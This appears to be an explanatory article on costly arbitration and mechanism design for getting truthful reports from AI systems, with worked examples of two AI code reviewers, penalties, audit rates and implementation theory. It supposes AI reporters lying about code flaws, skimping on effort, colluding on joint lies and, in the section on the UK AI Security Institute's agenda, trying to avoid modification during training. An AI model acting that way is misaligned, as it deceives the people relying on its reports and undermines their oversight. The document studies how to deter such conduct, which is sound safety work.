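# Costly arbitration as a way to get truthful reports from AI systems

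## What is costly arbitration between two reports?

Costly arbitration is a method for getting truthful answers from parties who know more than the person asking. Two parties report separately on the same question. If the reports agree, the person asking accepts them. If they differ, that person may pay an expensive third party to find out which report is right, and whoever gave the false one is penalized. Economists worked out such rules for people and firms, and some researchers now want to know whether similar rules could make AI systems report honestly on their outputs and abilities.

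A software company about to release a long piece of code might ask two AI systems whether it contains a serious flaw, such as one that would let an attacker steal customers' data. Their answers are cheap. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an announcement by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says an automated review costs $15–25 and takes around 20 minutes on average. Expert review costs far more. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that arranges security audits, reports an average cost of $74,000 for each of the ten audits in its 2022–2023 programme for Amazon Web Services.

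These prices are not fully comparable, since the automated review covers one proposed change and the audit covers a whole project. Audits can also cost less. OSTIF (2025) counted 60 audits completed or in progress in 2024 on $1.85 million, or about $31,000 each, in a year when its work included lightweight audits of 25 AI projects. Even at that price, few companies would pay for an audit of every answer an AI system gives them.

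### The scheme, step by step

The company in this example is the principal, the party that needs the truth and sets the rules. A user or a regulator could also be the principal. The two AI systems are the reporters. The principal announces the rules, then gives the code to both reporters, and each answers without seeing the other's answer.

The principal compares the answers. If both reporters say that the code has no serious flaw, the company releases it. If both say that it has one, the company sends the code back for repair. The company does not pay for an expert in either case.

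If the answers differ, the principal sends the case to an arbiter, in this example a professional security auditor, with probability *q*, called the arbitration rate. Otherwise, the principal follows a default rule that it fixed beforehand. A cautious company's default would be to hold back the release, as if the flaw were there.

An arbiter who takes the case examines the code and upholds one of the two reports. Experts make mistakes, so the scheme includes the arbiter's accuracy, *a*, the probability that the arbiter upholds the true report. The reporter whose report is rejected receives a penalty, *F*, and the other receives a bounty, *W*, which may be zero. Some versions add a spot check, a random review that the principal carries out whether or not the reports agree.

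The principal hopes for an equilibrium in which both reporters tell the truth. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no reporter can gain by changing only its own. If one AI system answers truthfully and the other lies about the flaw, their answers conflict, which may bring in the auditor. Whether the liar still gains depends on *q*, *a*, *F* and *W*. Truth-telling may not be the only equilibrium, because two reporters that give the same false answer do not disagree.

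### Why a principal would want it

Expert attention is already scarce in this kind of work. In early 2026 Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By late May human experts, most of them at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these, a little over a quarter. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to check, report and repair the flaws, and some of the volunteers who maintain the software asked the company to slow down.

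Ordinary programming has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer tripled within a year and that review could not keep up. Its automated reviewer now runs on nearly every internal change, and the share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A human still has to approve every change.

Costly arbitration uses expert time only where two reports conflict. Suppose the company has many codebases to check. An audit costs $74,000, and a report on a whole codebase costs, say, $500. Both AI systems answer honestly, but each gets one codebase in twenty wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The reports then differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. If each conflict is audited with probability *q* = 1/2, the auditor checks 4.75% of all codebases, at an average cost of $3,515 per codebase. Adding $1,000 for the two reports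 gives $4,515, about 6% of the cost of auditing every codebase.

The saving reduces accuracy. In 0.25% of cases both systems are wrong and the company never finds out. The default rule decides half of the disagreements, and it sometimes holds back good code. The 0.25% figure also depends on the two systems making mistakes independently, which may well not hold for AI systems trained on similar data.

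If the reporters might lie, the possibility of arbitration can also deter them in cases the principal never pays anyone to investigate, much as a tax authority can influence many more returns than it audits. But the threat has to be credible. Once the reports disagree, arbitration is expensive, and applying the default rule costs nothing more. If the reporters can predict that the principal will always apply the default rule, the announced arbitration rate won't deter them. The principal therefore needs some way to bind itself, for instance by paying the auditor in advance or letting an outsider run the random draw.

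### How it differs from voting, spot checks and legal arbitration

In a majority vote, the principal asks several systems and takes the most common answer, without anyone examining the code. If there are only two reporters and they disagree, there is no majority. With three or more, the count shows only which answer is popular. If the principal also rewards systems for siding with the majority, each one does best by giving the answer it expects from the others, whether or not it is true.

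Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics and computer science, improves on a plain vote by scoring each report against other reports, with formulas designed to reward honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to evaluating and training language models on tasks where strong supervision is unavailable. Peer prediction suits questions that no expert can settle, whereas costly arbitration compares reports only to decide when to ask an expert, so it needs questions that an expert can answer.

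Spot checks also use an expert, but they spread the effort evenly across reports. In the example above, a company that audited 4.75% of its codebases at random would spend as much on auditors as it does under arbitration, and any given false report would have a 4.75% chance of being audited. Under arbitration, if one reporter lies and the other answers honestly, their reports contradict each other 95% of the time, and the company calls an auditor in half of those cases. The false report then has a 47.5% chance of being audited, ten times as high for the same spending. This advantage disappears when both reporters give the same false answer, because comparing their reports reveals nothing. A spot check can still catch the false answer, which is the main reason to combine the two methods.

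The arbiter's job in this scheme is to establish a fact. The word "arbitration" usually refers to a private alternative to a court, in which parties to a dispute accept the decision of a neutral person. Many such disputes are about bargaining. When a union and an employer cannot agree on a wage, for example, neither side's figure is true or false, and the arbitrator picks or constructs a settlement. The role of AI also differs. In this scheme the AI is the party whose word is in doubt, whereas in legal arbitration it tends to be the arbiter. For example, Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test of which language model ought to decide a case, using real disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange.

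Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, come closer. Someone has to declare what happened before the winners can collect. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) describes the existing choice as between fast but brittle automation and accurate but costly human arbitration. Kota tests whether several language models together determine outcomes more accurately than one.

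### Lies, honest errors and lack of effort

Suppose the auditor finds a serious flaw in code that one of the systems had declared clean. The system may have found the flaw and denied it, which is a lie. It may have read all the code carefully and missed the flaw, which is an honest error. Or it may have skimmed the first few files and guessed, which is lack of effort.

Telling these apart takes evidence about what the system knew. *Trilemma* (2026), in which AI agents argue over task assignments on behalf of employees, offers a workable test for lies. A message counts as a false claim if it makes a concrete assertion that contradicts information the agent had already read. For example, one agent had read that its employee was badly underprepared for a task and would fail to deliver it in two weeks, but claimed that she could deliver it. A further stage of judging checked whether the agent's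 written reasoning acknowledged the deception. The reasoning had to connect the employee's lack of preparation to the claim that she could deliver, not just mention it. This kind of judgement needs a complete record of what the agent read and access to its reasoning, and a principal often has neither.

The arbiter in the two-report scheme has an easier job because the ruling is about the code, not the reporter's state of mind. People usually treat falsehood differently. *Truthful AI* points out that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and that it is unclear how to apply that standard to an AI system. Costly arbitration avoids this difficulty, but it also penalises honest errors.

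A penalty can deter lying directly, because a reporter that knows the truth can state it. It can also deter laziness if careful work makes a correct answer more likely. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) points out that when finding the true value takes effort and the principal cannot check the answer, the agent has a strong incentive to give an arbitrary one. The prospect of an arbiter gives the agent a reason to do the work, but the reason is weak when most code is sound, because answering "no flaw" without checking is then usually right.

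Penalties do less to prevent honest errors. If a reporter is already doing its best on that codebase, a larger penalty cannot make it more accurate, although the reporter might decline to answer or admit doubt if the rules allow it. Training is a partial exception, because a developer who penalises a model's mistakes over many examples may make its later reports more accurate, though not the reports already penalised.

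### What an AI system can lose

A fine works on people because they want to keep their money. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a lower reward in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it in a stage called post-training, where they score its behaviour and reinforce what scores well. They can give a low score to a report that the arbiter rejects. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat such rewards as incentives and note that the designer need not spend money to raise them. They also assume that rewards have no upper limit, whereas a person can lose only what he or she owns. In their most favourable example, where agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, these assumptions let the designer bring about any outcome. They offer this result as a benchmark, and it is far from clear that increasing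 the rewards in training changes a real model's behaviour proportionally.

A blunter penalty is to cut off a system's access to files, tools or the internet after a false report. This deters a system only if its present behaviour depends on what it will be able to do later.

The loss can also fall on the firm that runs the system, as a fine or a forfeited payment. *Truthful AI* argues that rules on such indirect responsibility have a vital role, because nobody can hold an AI system accountable as they would an employee. A firm with money at stake has reason to choose a more honest model or pay for a more thorough check.

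Bergemann and colleagues allow "AI preferences" to be read as shorthand for coherent behaviour, so none of this requires a view on whether AI systems really want anything. On that reading, a penalty works if false reports become rarer as the penalty grows, which experiments can test.

### Why a government institute is funding this work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project aims to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute posted its agenda for economists, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, on 1 August 2025.

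Economists could help with AI safety because AI systems may act strategically. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites sycophantic and deceptive behaviour in current models as arguable evidence of this. A safety method that works only because a model has not yet found a way around it may fail with a more capable model. Economists work out the best response to a set of rules and design the rules with that response in mind. The agenda applies this approach to honesty by studying what a strategic AI would choose to reveal, how stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether better rules can improve disclosure. An AI system that people could trust to be honest could also help them supervise other AI systems.

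The agenda does not list costly arbitration between two reports, but several of its open problems are relevant to it. Economic models usually assume that a person's goals are fixed, while a developer can change an AI system's goals in response to its behavior. A system that knows it is in training may therefore try to avoid modification, which makes it harder to use training reward as a penalty. AI systems may also find it easier than people to collude, for instance by showing each other their code or reasoning.

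In February 2026 the institute announced the fund's first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million and named a project by Bergemann, Morris and colleagues on the economics of rules, incentives and information. Applications have since closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. One open question on its agenda is what "independent" has to mean when a safety proposal relies on independent AI models.

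## How does the threat of arbitration change what it pays to report?

Economists began with a simpler case, called costly state verification, in which there is only one report and nothing to compare it with. One party knows a fact, and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. Townsend (1979) set out the basic model in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, and it can describe a firm that raises money from an investor for a project whose return only the firm can see. If nobody checks, the firm will report whichever return requires the smallest payment, so the contract has to set a single payment for all the unchecked cases. Townsend showed that the best contract without randomness looks like ordinary debt. The firm either pays the fixed sum or, if its return is too low, declares default, bears the cost of an audit and pays the investor less.

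Auditing every default is wasteful. If an audit is certain, a firm with a high return loses everything by falsely declaring default, so it strictly prefers to pay the debt. The investor could audit slightly less often and the firm would still prefer to pay, and both sides can share the money saved on audits.

### Random checks on one reporter

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out how to choose the audit rates when a principal collects money from people whose wealth it cannot see, such as taxpayers, or villagers facing bandits who demand tribute. One of their examples has three levels of wealth. Half the population has 1 unit, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme has these terms:

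| Reported wealth | Payment if there is no audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

The principal takes everything from anyone it catches lying. A person with 3 units keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. If that person claims to have 2, they have an 80% chance of avoiding an audit and keeping 1 unit, so the lie is also worth 0.8 on average. If they claim to have 1, they have a 40% chance of keeping 2 units, which is worth the same. The audit rates are just high enough that lying gains nothing. After paying for audits, the principal keeps an average of 1.1 units per person, compared with 1 under the best scheme without random audits.

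Nobody gains by pretending to be rich, so the principal never audits the highest report. Likewise, if the only tempting lie in a code review is "no serious flaw", the principal can spot-check only the reviews that say this, though this saves little when most code is sound. In the example, the principal also refunds the whole payment to people with 2 units when an audit confirms their report. Border and Sobel found that, in efficient schemes, an audit never leaves an honest person worse off, because rewarding verified honesty makes lying less attractive and lets the principal audit less.

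Suppose an AI system reporting on code gains *g* = 10 if the principal acts on its false report and loses *F* = 40 if a reviewer rejects the report. A truthful report that the principal accepts earns zero. If the reviewer never makes mistakes and the principal spot-checks a share *s* of reports, a lie earns 10(1 − *s*) − 40*s* on average, which is negative once *s* exceeds 20%.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes the calculation less favourable in two ways. Some lies survive the check, so a lie now earns

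10(1 − *s*) + *s*(0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 40) = 10 − 45*s*.

The reviewer also wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest reports it checks, so the expected payoff from an honest report is −4*s* instead of zero. This is higher than the expected payoff from a false report, 10 − 45*s*, only if *s* is above 10/41, or about 24%. If a review costs 100, the principal spends about 24 per case at that rate.

The principal could spend less by also rewarding reports that the reviewer upholds, as Border and Sobel's refunds suggest. With a reward of 20 for each upheld report, the required review rate falls to 17.5%. The rewards cost about 3 per case if the principal pays them in money, and nothing if they are only higher scores in training.

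*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives a general rule for contracts in which an AI agent declares its own type. To deter a false declaration, the penalty must be at least the gain from the lie divided by the probability of detecting it. If the lie is profitable and cannot be detected, no finite penalty will deter it. The principal then has to improve its verification, remove the undetectable option from the contract, or accept that some agents will lie.

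### Adding a second report

Now the principal asks a second AI system the same question, and the second system tells the truth. If the first system lies, the reports differ. The principal then sends the disagreement to an arbiter with probability *q*, the arbitration rate, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide which report to follow.

If no arbiter is called, the lie succeeds half the time and is worth *g*/2 on average. If the arbiter takes the case, it wrongly upholds the lie with probability 1 − *a*, and the liar collects both the gain *g* and the bounty *W*. With probability *a* the arbiter gets it right and the liar pays *F*. The lie therefore earns

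(1 − *q*) × *g*/2 + *q* × [(1 − *a*)(*g* + *W*) − *aF*].

Telling the truth would have led to agreement and earned zero, so the lie is deterred when this expression is below zero (the deterrence condition). With *g* = 10, *F* = 40, *W* = 20 and *a* = 0.9, the expression becomes 5(1 − *q*) + *q*(3 − 36), or 5 − 38*q*. The principal therefore has to arbitrate more than 5/38 of disagreements, about 13%, to deter the lie.

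The required rate is lower than for spot checks mainly because the coin toss halves the expected gain from an unchecked lie. A system that tells the truth when its peer does also avoids review, so it can't be wrongly penalized.

The larger saving comes from the fact that honest reports rarely disagree. If each system makes a mistake 2% of the time, independently of the other, the reports differ in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of cases. Arbitrating 13% of those means reviewing about one case in 200, at an average cost of roughly 0.5 per case, compared with 24 for spot checks. The second report would add about 0.7 at the prices in the software example. Mistakes also weaken the deterrent slightly, because a lie will sometimes match a mistaken report from the other system. This raises the required arbitration rate from 13.2% to about 13.6%.

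At these rates the scheme deters lies but does little to reduce honest mistakes. Settling disagreements by coin toss is no more accurate than asking a single system, and so few disagreements reach the arbiter that the share of wrong decisions falls only from 2% to about 1.8%. A principal that wants fewer mistakes has to arbitrate more often than deterrence requires.

Spot checks can add mistakes. If the principal followed every verdict of a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the principal would often overturn reports that are right 98% of the time, and wrong decisions in the example would rise to about 4%. The same reviewer is much more useful after a disagreement, when one of the two reports must be wrong and the principal would otherwise toss a coin.

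The comparison of 0.5 with 24 assumes that the second system is honest, because the deterrence condition does not cover a lie that both systems tell. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) applies a stricter test to schemes that combine spot checks with peer prediction, which scores reports against one another. The test is how many checks a scheme needs to make truth-telling either the only equilibrium or the one that every reporter prefers. By that test, schemes that add peer prediction need more checks than spot-checking alone.

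Other comparisons of spot checks with peer prediction have come out differently. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts at least three measures that researchers have used to make this comparison, and finds that they give divergent, even contradictory, results. It shows that two of the measures are the same in certain contexts and explains why the third differs. How much a second report saves therefore depends on what the principal wants to guarantee, and deterring one liar when the other reporter is honest is a fairly modest goal.

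### Changing the default rule

Few companies would decide a release by coin toss, a default that simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose the company instead holds back the release whenever a disagreement is not arbitrated. A system that falsely reports "no serious flaw" then gains nothing from that disagreement. The first term of the deterrence condition becomes zero, leaving −33*q*, so any arbitration rate above zero is enough to deter the false report.

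This default holds back some good code and also rewards the opposite lie. A system that gained from delay could invent a flaw and get the delay whenever there was no arbitration. That lie earns 10(1 − *q*) − 33*q*, so deterring it takes an arbitration rate above 23%, higher than under the coin toss. A safe default works well only if the principal knows which way the reporters are tempted to lie.

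The required arbitration rate also depends on when the review happens. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) distinguishes audits before a decision from audits after it. In the example so far, the arbiter rules before the company acts, so a liar gains nothing from a report the arbiter rejects. If the company tossed its coin at once and called the arbiter later, a liar who won the toss would keep the gain even after being caught. The required arbitration rate would then rise from 13.2% to 14.7%. For spot checks on a single system, the same change raises the required rate from 24% to 31%.

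### When penalties have a limit

Larger penalties make reviews less necessary. Townsend noted that if there is no limit to how severe a punishment can be, the investor can make audits as rare as it likes but can never eliminate them. Border and Sobel trace a similar argument to the economics of crime, where very large fines imposed very rarely seem to deter offenders at almost no cost. They rejected this solution for their own model because people cannot pay more than they own and courts restrict the penalties a principal may impose.

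In the example, the required rates change as follows when only the penalty varies:

| Penalty *F* | Share of disagreements to arbitrate | Share of single reports to spot-check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 59% |
| 20 | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 13% | 24% |
| 80 | 7% | 14% |
| 400 | 1.4% | 3% |

With a penalty below about 3.3, even arbitrating every disagreement would not deter lying, because the liar has a one-in-ten chance of winning both the gain and the bounty. The bounty slightly weakens deterrence here. Without it, a penalty of 40 would require an arbitration rate of 12.5% instead of 13.2%. A bounty is more useful against joint lies, where it can reward one system for contradicting the other.

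An AI system can be penalized only up to what it or its operator can lose. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses reputation as the penalty. AI agents report one another's misconduct, and an agent whose reports turn out to be false loses influence over which later reports lead to a check. If a true report restores as much reputation as a false one destroys, an agent can mix the two and stay in good standing indefinitely. Making a false report count three times as much as a true one helps, but an agent whose reports are half false still settles at a reputation of 0.25 and loses nothing more by continuing. Making each successive false report harder to offset fixes this, because the agent's reputation then keeps falling.

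A smaller penalty can also be enough when reporting is repeated. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, study customers who report their own electricity use to a utility that only sometimes sees the true figure. The utility charges a penalty proportional to the change between one report and the next. A customer who under-reports in one round therefore risks a penalty in the next, when the utility may see the true, higher figure. If the utility sees the true figure half the time, the penalty needed for complete honesty is 3 times the change in a two-round game, about 2.1 times in a five-round game, and close to 2 times in a very long one. The method relies on the customer's true use staying roughly constant, and AI systems that report on a different piece of code each time have no such constant figure.

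### When the arbiter is less accurate

With the other numbers back at their original values, the principal has to arbitrate more than a fraction 5/(70*a* − 25) of disagreements, where *a* is the arbiter's accuracy. That threshold is 21% at an accuracy of 0.7 and 50% at 0.5. Below an accuracy of about 0.43, deterrence fails even if the arbiter hears every disagreement. Spot checks on one system are more sensitive to the reviewer's accuracy and fail when it is below about 0.56.

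An arbiter that is right only half the time can still deter lying. A liar who comes before it has an even chance of winning 30 or losing 40, an average loss of 5, and can avoid the gamble by agreeing with a truthful peer. The expected loss from disagreeing deters the lie, and it would also push a system to agree with a peer that was wrong.

An honest system can therefore also lose from arbitration. In a dispute that reaches the arbiter, it wins 20 if the arbiter is right, which happens with probability *a*, and loses 40 otherwise, so it gains on average only if *a* is above two-thirds. With a less accurate arbiter, a system that expects its peer to be wrong has a reason to copy the wrong answer, even though the same arbiter may be accurate enough to deter a lone liar.

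### Why the principal might not go through with it

All these figures assume that the principal carries out the reviews it has announced. If the threat works, the reports are honest, so the principal learns little from a costly review and has reason to skip it. As Border and Sobel put it, a principal who has induced truthful reports "knows what an audit will reveal". In their model, the principal may also owe the honest taxpayer a refund after the audit, which is another reason to skip it. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) makes the same point about regulators and adds that the fines must be enforceable and collectible.

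A principal might lose 1,000 by acting on a false report and be able to buy an infallible check for 100. If it decides case by case, it will buy the check only when it thinks at least 10% of reports are false. Complete honesty is then impossible, because the principal would stop checking and lying would be safe again. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studied contracts that must give the principal a reason to audit and the agent a reason to comply. Under these contracts, the principal tolerates some non-compliance and audits more often than it would if it could commit in advance. Di Porto fitted a model to Italian tax audits and estimated the loss from decentralised enforcement compared with a policy of commitment.

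A second report makes the problem less severe. When two reports contradict each other, one is wrong, and a coin toss will pick the wrong one half the time. An infallible arbiter costing 100 is then worth paying for if a wrong decision would cost more than 200. If the arbiter is right only 90% of the time, that threshold rises to 250. For a spot check on a single report that is wrong only 2% of the time, the threshold is 5,000 even with an infallible reviewer. So a principal with a lot at stake may want to arbitrate disagreements even without having promised to. Commitment matters most when the stakes are low compared with the cost of the arbiter, or when a safe default has already removed most of the harm.

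One way for the principal to commit is to give up the choice of which cases to review. Townsend's random audits rely on a device, such as an urn, that both sides know will produce the agreed probabilities. A developer could have an outsider make the draw in public after the reports are in. The developer then couldn't quietly decide that no case had come up for review, but might still refuse to pay for the review when a case was drawn.

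Paying for inspections in advance removes the financial reason to refuse them. According to *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), an earlier model by Jost leads to a contract in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost, so skipping it saves nothing. With AI systems, it would be safer to send the unspent money to an unrelated third party, because a reporter's operator would profit from every skipped review if it received the money.

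The principal can also hand decisions about audits to someone else. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government unable to bind itself to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, by giving a manager authority over the audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. The government could not achieve this by committing itself directly to the same totals. In *Mediated audits*, the agent reports to a mediator, who randomly selects a contract. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it does not learn everything that might persuade it to skip the audit.

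Delegation works only if the outsider stays independent. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor can be useless if the party under audit can compromise it fairly easily. Even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't make auditing worthwhile in that case, which they take as an argument for independent external auditors. This gives an AI developer a reason to avoid an arbiter whose future work depends on the firm that supplies one of the reporters.

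Binding rules prevent the principal from using what it learns later. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares two ways of verifying a company auditor's clean report. In one, an investor representative fixes the amount of verification before the auditor starts work. In the other, the representative decides afterwards, using private information and without having committed to anything. A principal dealing with AI reporters could combine the two. It could use a public draw to send 14% of disagreements to the arbiter, just above the rate that deterrence requires in the example, and keep a separate budget for cases that look suspicious.

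## Can the rules be written so that truth is the only stable outcome?

Arbitrating 14% of disagreements stops one AI system from lying if the other tells the truth, but it doesn't stop both from lying. Suppose the code has a flaw, both systems deny it, and each gains 10 when the principal acts on the false report. If one of them switches to the truth, the reports conflict. Without an arbiter the lie still wins the coin toss half the time, which is worth 5 to the truthful system. With an arbiter who is right 90% of the time, the truthful system usually collects the bounty of 20, and otherwise loses 40 but keeps the 10. At an arbitration rate of *q*, the switch earns

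5(1 − *q*) + *q*(0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30) = 5 + 10*q*.

That is 6.4 when *q* is 14%, which is less than the 10 each system earns from the joint lie. Neither system gains by abandoning the lie on its own, so the joint lie is also an equilibrium.

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) describes a simple scheme in which a principal asks everyone for the facts, acts on the answer if they agree, and imposes an outcome that everyone dislikes if they don't. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is any lie they all tell. Moore and Repullo doubt that people will settle on the truth just because it is the obvious thing to say, since they may prefer one of the false equilibria. For example, if a manager's incentive scheme has an equilibrium in which the whole team shirks, and the team prefers it, the team will probably choose it.

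Full implementation requires every equilibrium to give the outcome the principal wants. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, contrasts it with partial implementation, a weaker standard that requires at least one such equilibrium.

In the software example, the principal can meet this standard by raising the arbitration rate to 15% and the bounty to 50. A system that contradicts a lying peer then earns 10.55 on average, more than the 10 from joining the lie, and a system that lies alone loses 0.25. Each system therefore earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, although both would still earn more if they could commit to lying together.

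This solution depends on an arbiter who can examine the code. Most of the economic theory deals with a harder problem, in which the parties know the facts but no outsider can verify them.

### Maskin's condition

A standard example is the sale of a single good, which is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and the seller both know the quality, but a court cannot tell. The two want a contract under which the buyer always pays what the good is worth to the buyer.

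The economist Eric Maskin showed that a one-stage scheme can fully implement a rule only if the rule satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the rule selects an outcome under one set of facts. If the facts change, and nobody now ranks that outcome lower against any alternative, the rule must still select it.

The contract fails this condition. When quality is low, it sets a price of 10. When quality is high, a sale at 10 is more attractive to the buyer and equally attractive to the seller. The condition therefore requires a sale at 10 here too, but the contract sets a price of 14.

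To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some scheme implemented the contract. When quality is low, there must be a pair of messages that leads to a sale at 10 and that neither party wants to change. Now suppose quality is high and the parties send the same messages. If either party changed its message, it would face the same alternatives as before, and the higher quality doesn't make any of them more attractive to that party relative to a sale at 10. So the messages are still an equilibrium, and the buyer gets a good worth 14 for 10.

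Any rule that makes people pay according to what only they know is likely to violate monotonicity. Moore and Repullo point out that monotonicity looks harmless at first. If a town should build a bridge, it should still build it when one household comes to value the bridge more. But if each household's contribution rises with the value it places on the bridge, that household should now pay more, so the rule is not monotonic.

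### A challenge and a test offer

Moore and Repullo got around Maskin's condition by having the parties move in stages. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, set out a version of their mechanism for the sale, using an example from Hart and Moore:

1. The buyer announces the quality. If the buyer says "high", the buyer pays 14 and the sale is complete.
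2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept this and receive 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and gets a test offer to buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts the offer, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The third party only holds the money and doesn't need to know anything about the good.

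We can solve this by starting from the end. By the time the buyer considers the test offer, the first fine is already lost, so it doesn't affect the choice. With a high-quality good, the buyer gains 14 − 6 = 8 by accepting the test price and 14/2 = 7 from the coin toss, so the buyer accepts. With a low-quality good, the buyer gains 10 − 6 = 4 by accepting and 10/2 = 5 from the coin toss, so the buyer refuses. At this test price, the buyer accepts goods worth more than 12 and refuses goods worth less.

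Suppose that quality is high and the buyer has said "low". The seller expects the buyer to accept the test offer, which would bring in 6 + 9 = 15 instead of 10, so the seller challenges. The lying buyer ends up with 8 − 9 = −1. An honest buyer would have paid 14 for a good worth 14 and ended with zero, so any fine above 8 leaves the liar worse off. If quality really is low, the seller expects a challenge to end in a refusal and a fine, and so does not challenge the honest announcement. The buyer therefore reports honestly whether quality is high or low, and nobody pays a fine.

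The order of moves matters because it rules out an empty threat. The buyer could say "low" about a high-quality good and threaten to refuse the test offer if challenged. A seller who believed this would accept 10, and in a one-stage scheme these two plans would form an equilibrium. But once the offer has been made, refusing it costs the buyer 1. Moore and Repullo therefore look only at subgame-perfect equilibria, in which parties make only threats they would carry out. They found that such equilibria can implement almost any rule in settings with money or another divisible private good, using no more than three stages. For two parties, the result needs somewhat stronger conditions.

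### What slight doubts do

Moore and Repullo assume that both parties know the quality, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly. In their first example, each party receives a private signal of quality. Both signals are almost always right, and when they differ, the buyer's is far more likely to be correct.

If high and low quality are equally likely and the chance of a wrong signal is about 1%, a seller who sees a high signal is 99% sure that quality is high. Suppose the buyer then announces "low". A seller who expects honesty infers that the buyer saw a low signal, trusts that signal more than their own, and becomes 99.5% sure that quality is low, so challenging looks like a mistake. The buyer can foresee this, so if the seller expects honesty, the buyer has a reason to say "low" even after seeing a high signal.

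More accurate signals don't help. If the chance of an error is 0.1%, the seller becomes 99.95% sure that quality is low. Aghion and colleagues also show that, with signals of this kind, no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the doubts shrink, even if the parties can randomise.

The empty threat returns in the second example, where the low signal is nearly always the correct one when the two signals differ. The buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. A challenge would therefore be a surprise, and the theory leaves the buyer some freedom in how to interpret it. If the buyer takes it as a sign that the seller saw a low signal, the buyer concludes that quality is low and refuses the test offer, so the threat to refuse is credible. This inference is odd, because a seller with a low signal has the least reason to challenge the word "low", but the usual definition of equilibrium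 permits it. The buyer then pays 10 for every good, however small the doubts are.

Aghion and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a mechanism with finitely many possible moves implements a rule that violates Maskin's monotonicity condition, some arbitrarily small doubts will create a bad equilibrium. Adding stages to the mechanism avoids this condition only if the parties' shared knowledge is perfect.

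How worrying this is depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with that. This excludes the second example, where the buyer trusts the seller's signal about what the good is worth to the buyer. The first example is still allowed, so part of the problem remains.

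### Reporting at the same time

Two of the economists who found this weakness, Holden and Kunimoto, later helped design a mechanism that avoids much of it. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) calls it the simultaneous report (SR) mechanism and reports that it also performed well with people in the laboratory. Sun, one of the paper's five authors, had set out an early version, applied to the same sale, in a doctoral thesis (*Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, 2015).

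In Sun's version, the buyer and the seller each report the quality without seeing the other's report. If they agree, the sale goes ahead at 14 or 10. If they disagree, the buyer pays the fine of 9 and chooses between the good at 6 and the coin toss, as before. This choice shows which quality the buyer believes the good has. The seller ends up with 15 if the seller's own report matches it and loses 9 if it doesn't. For a high-quality good, the payoffs are:

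| | Seller reports "high" | Seller reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports "high" | Buyer 0, seller 14 | Buyer −1, seller −9 |
| Buyer reports "low" | Buyer −1, seller 15 | Buyer 4, seller 10 |

The seller does better by reporting "high" in both rows. A buyer who realises this will report "high" too, because 0 is better than −1. The joint lie in the bottom right corner would give the buyer 4, but the seller can earn 5 more by contradicting it. The same reasoning leads both to report "low" when quality is low.

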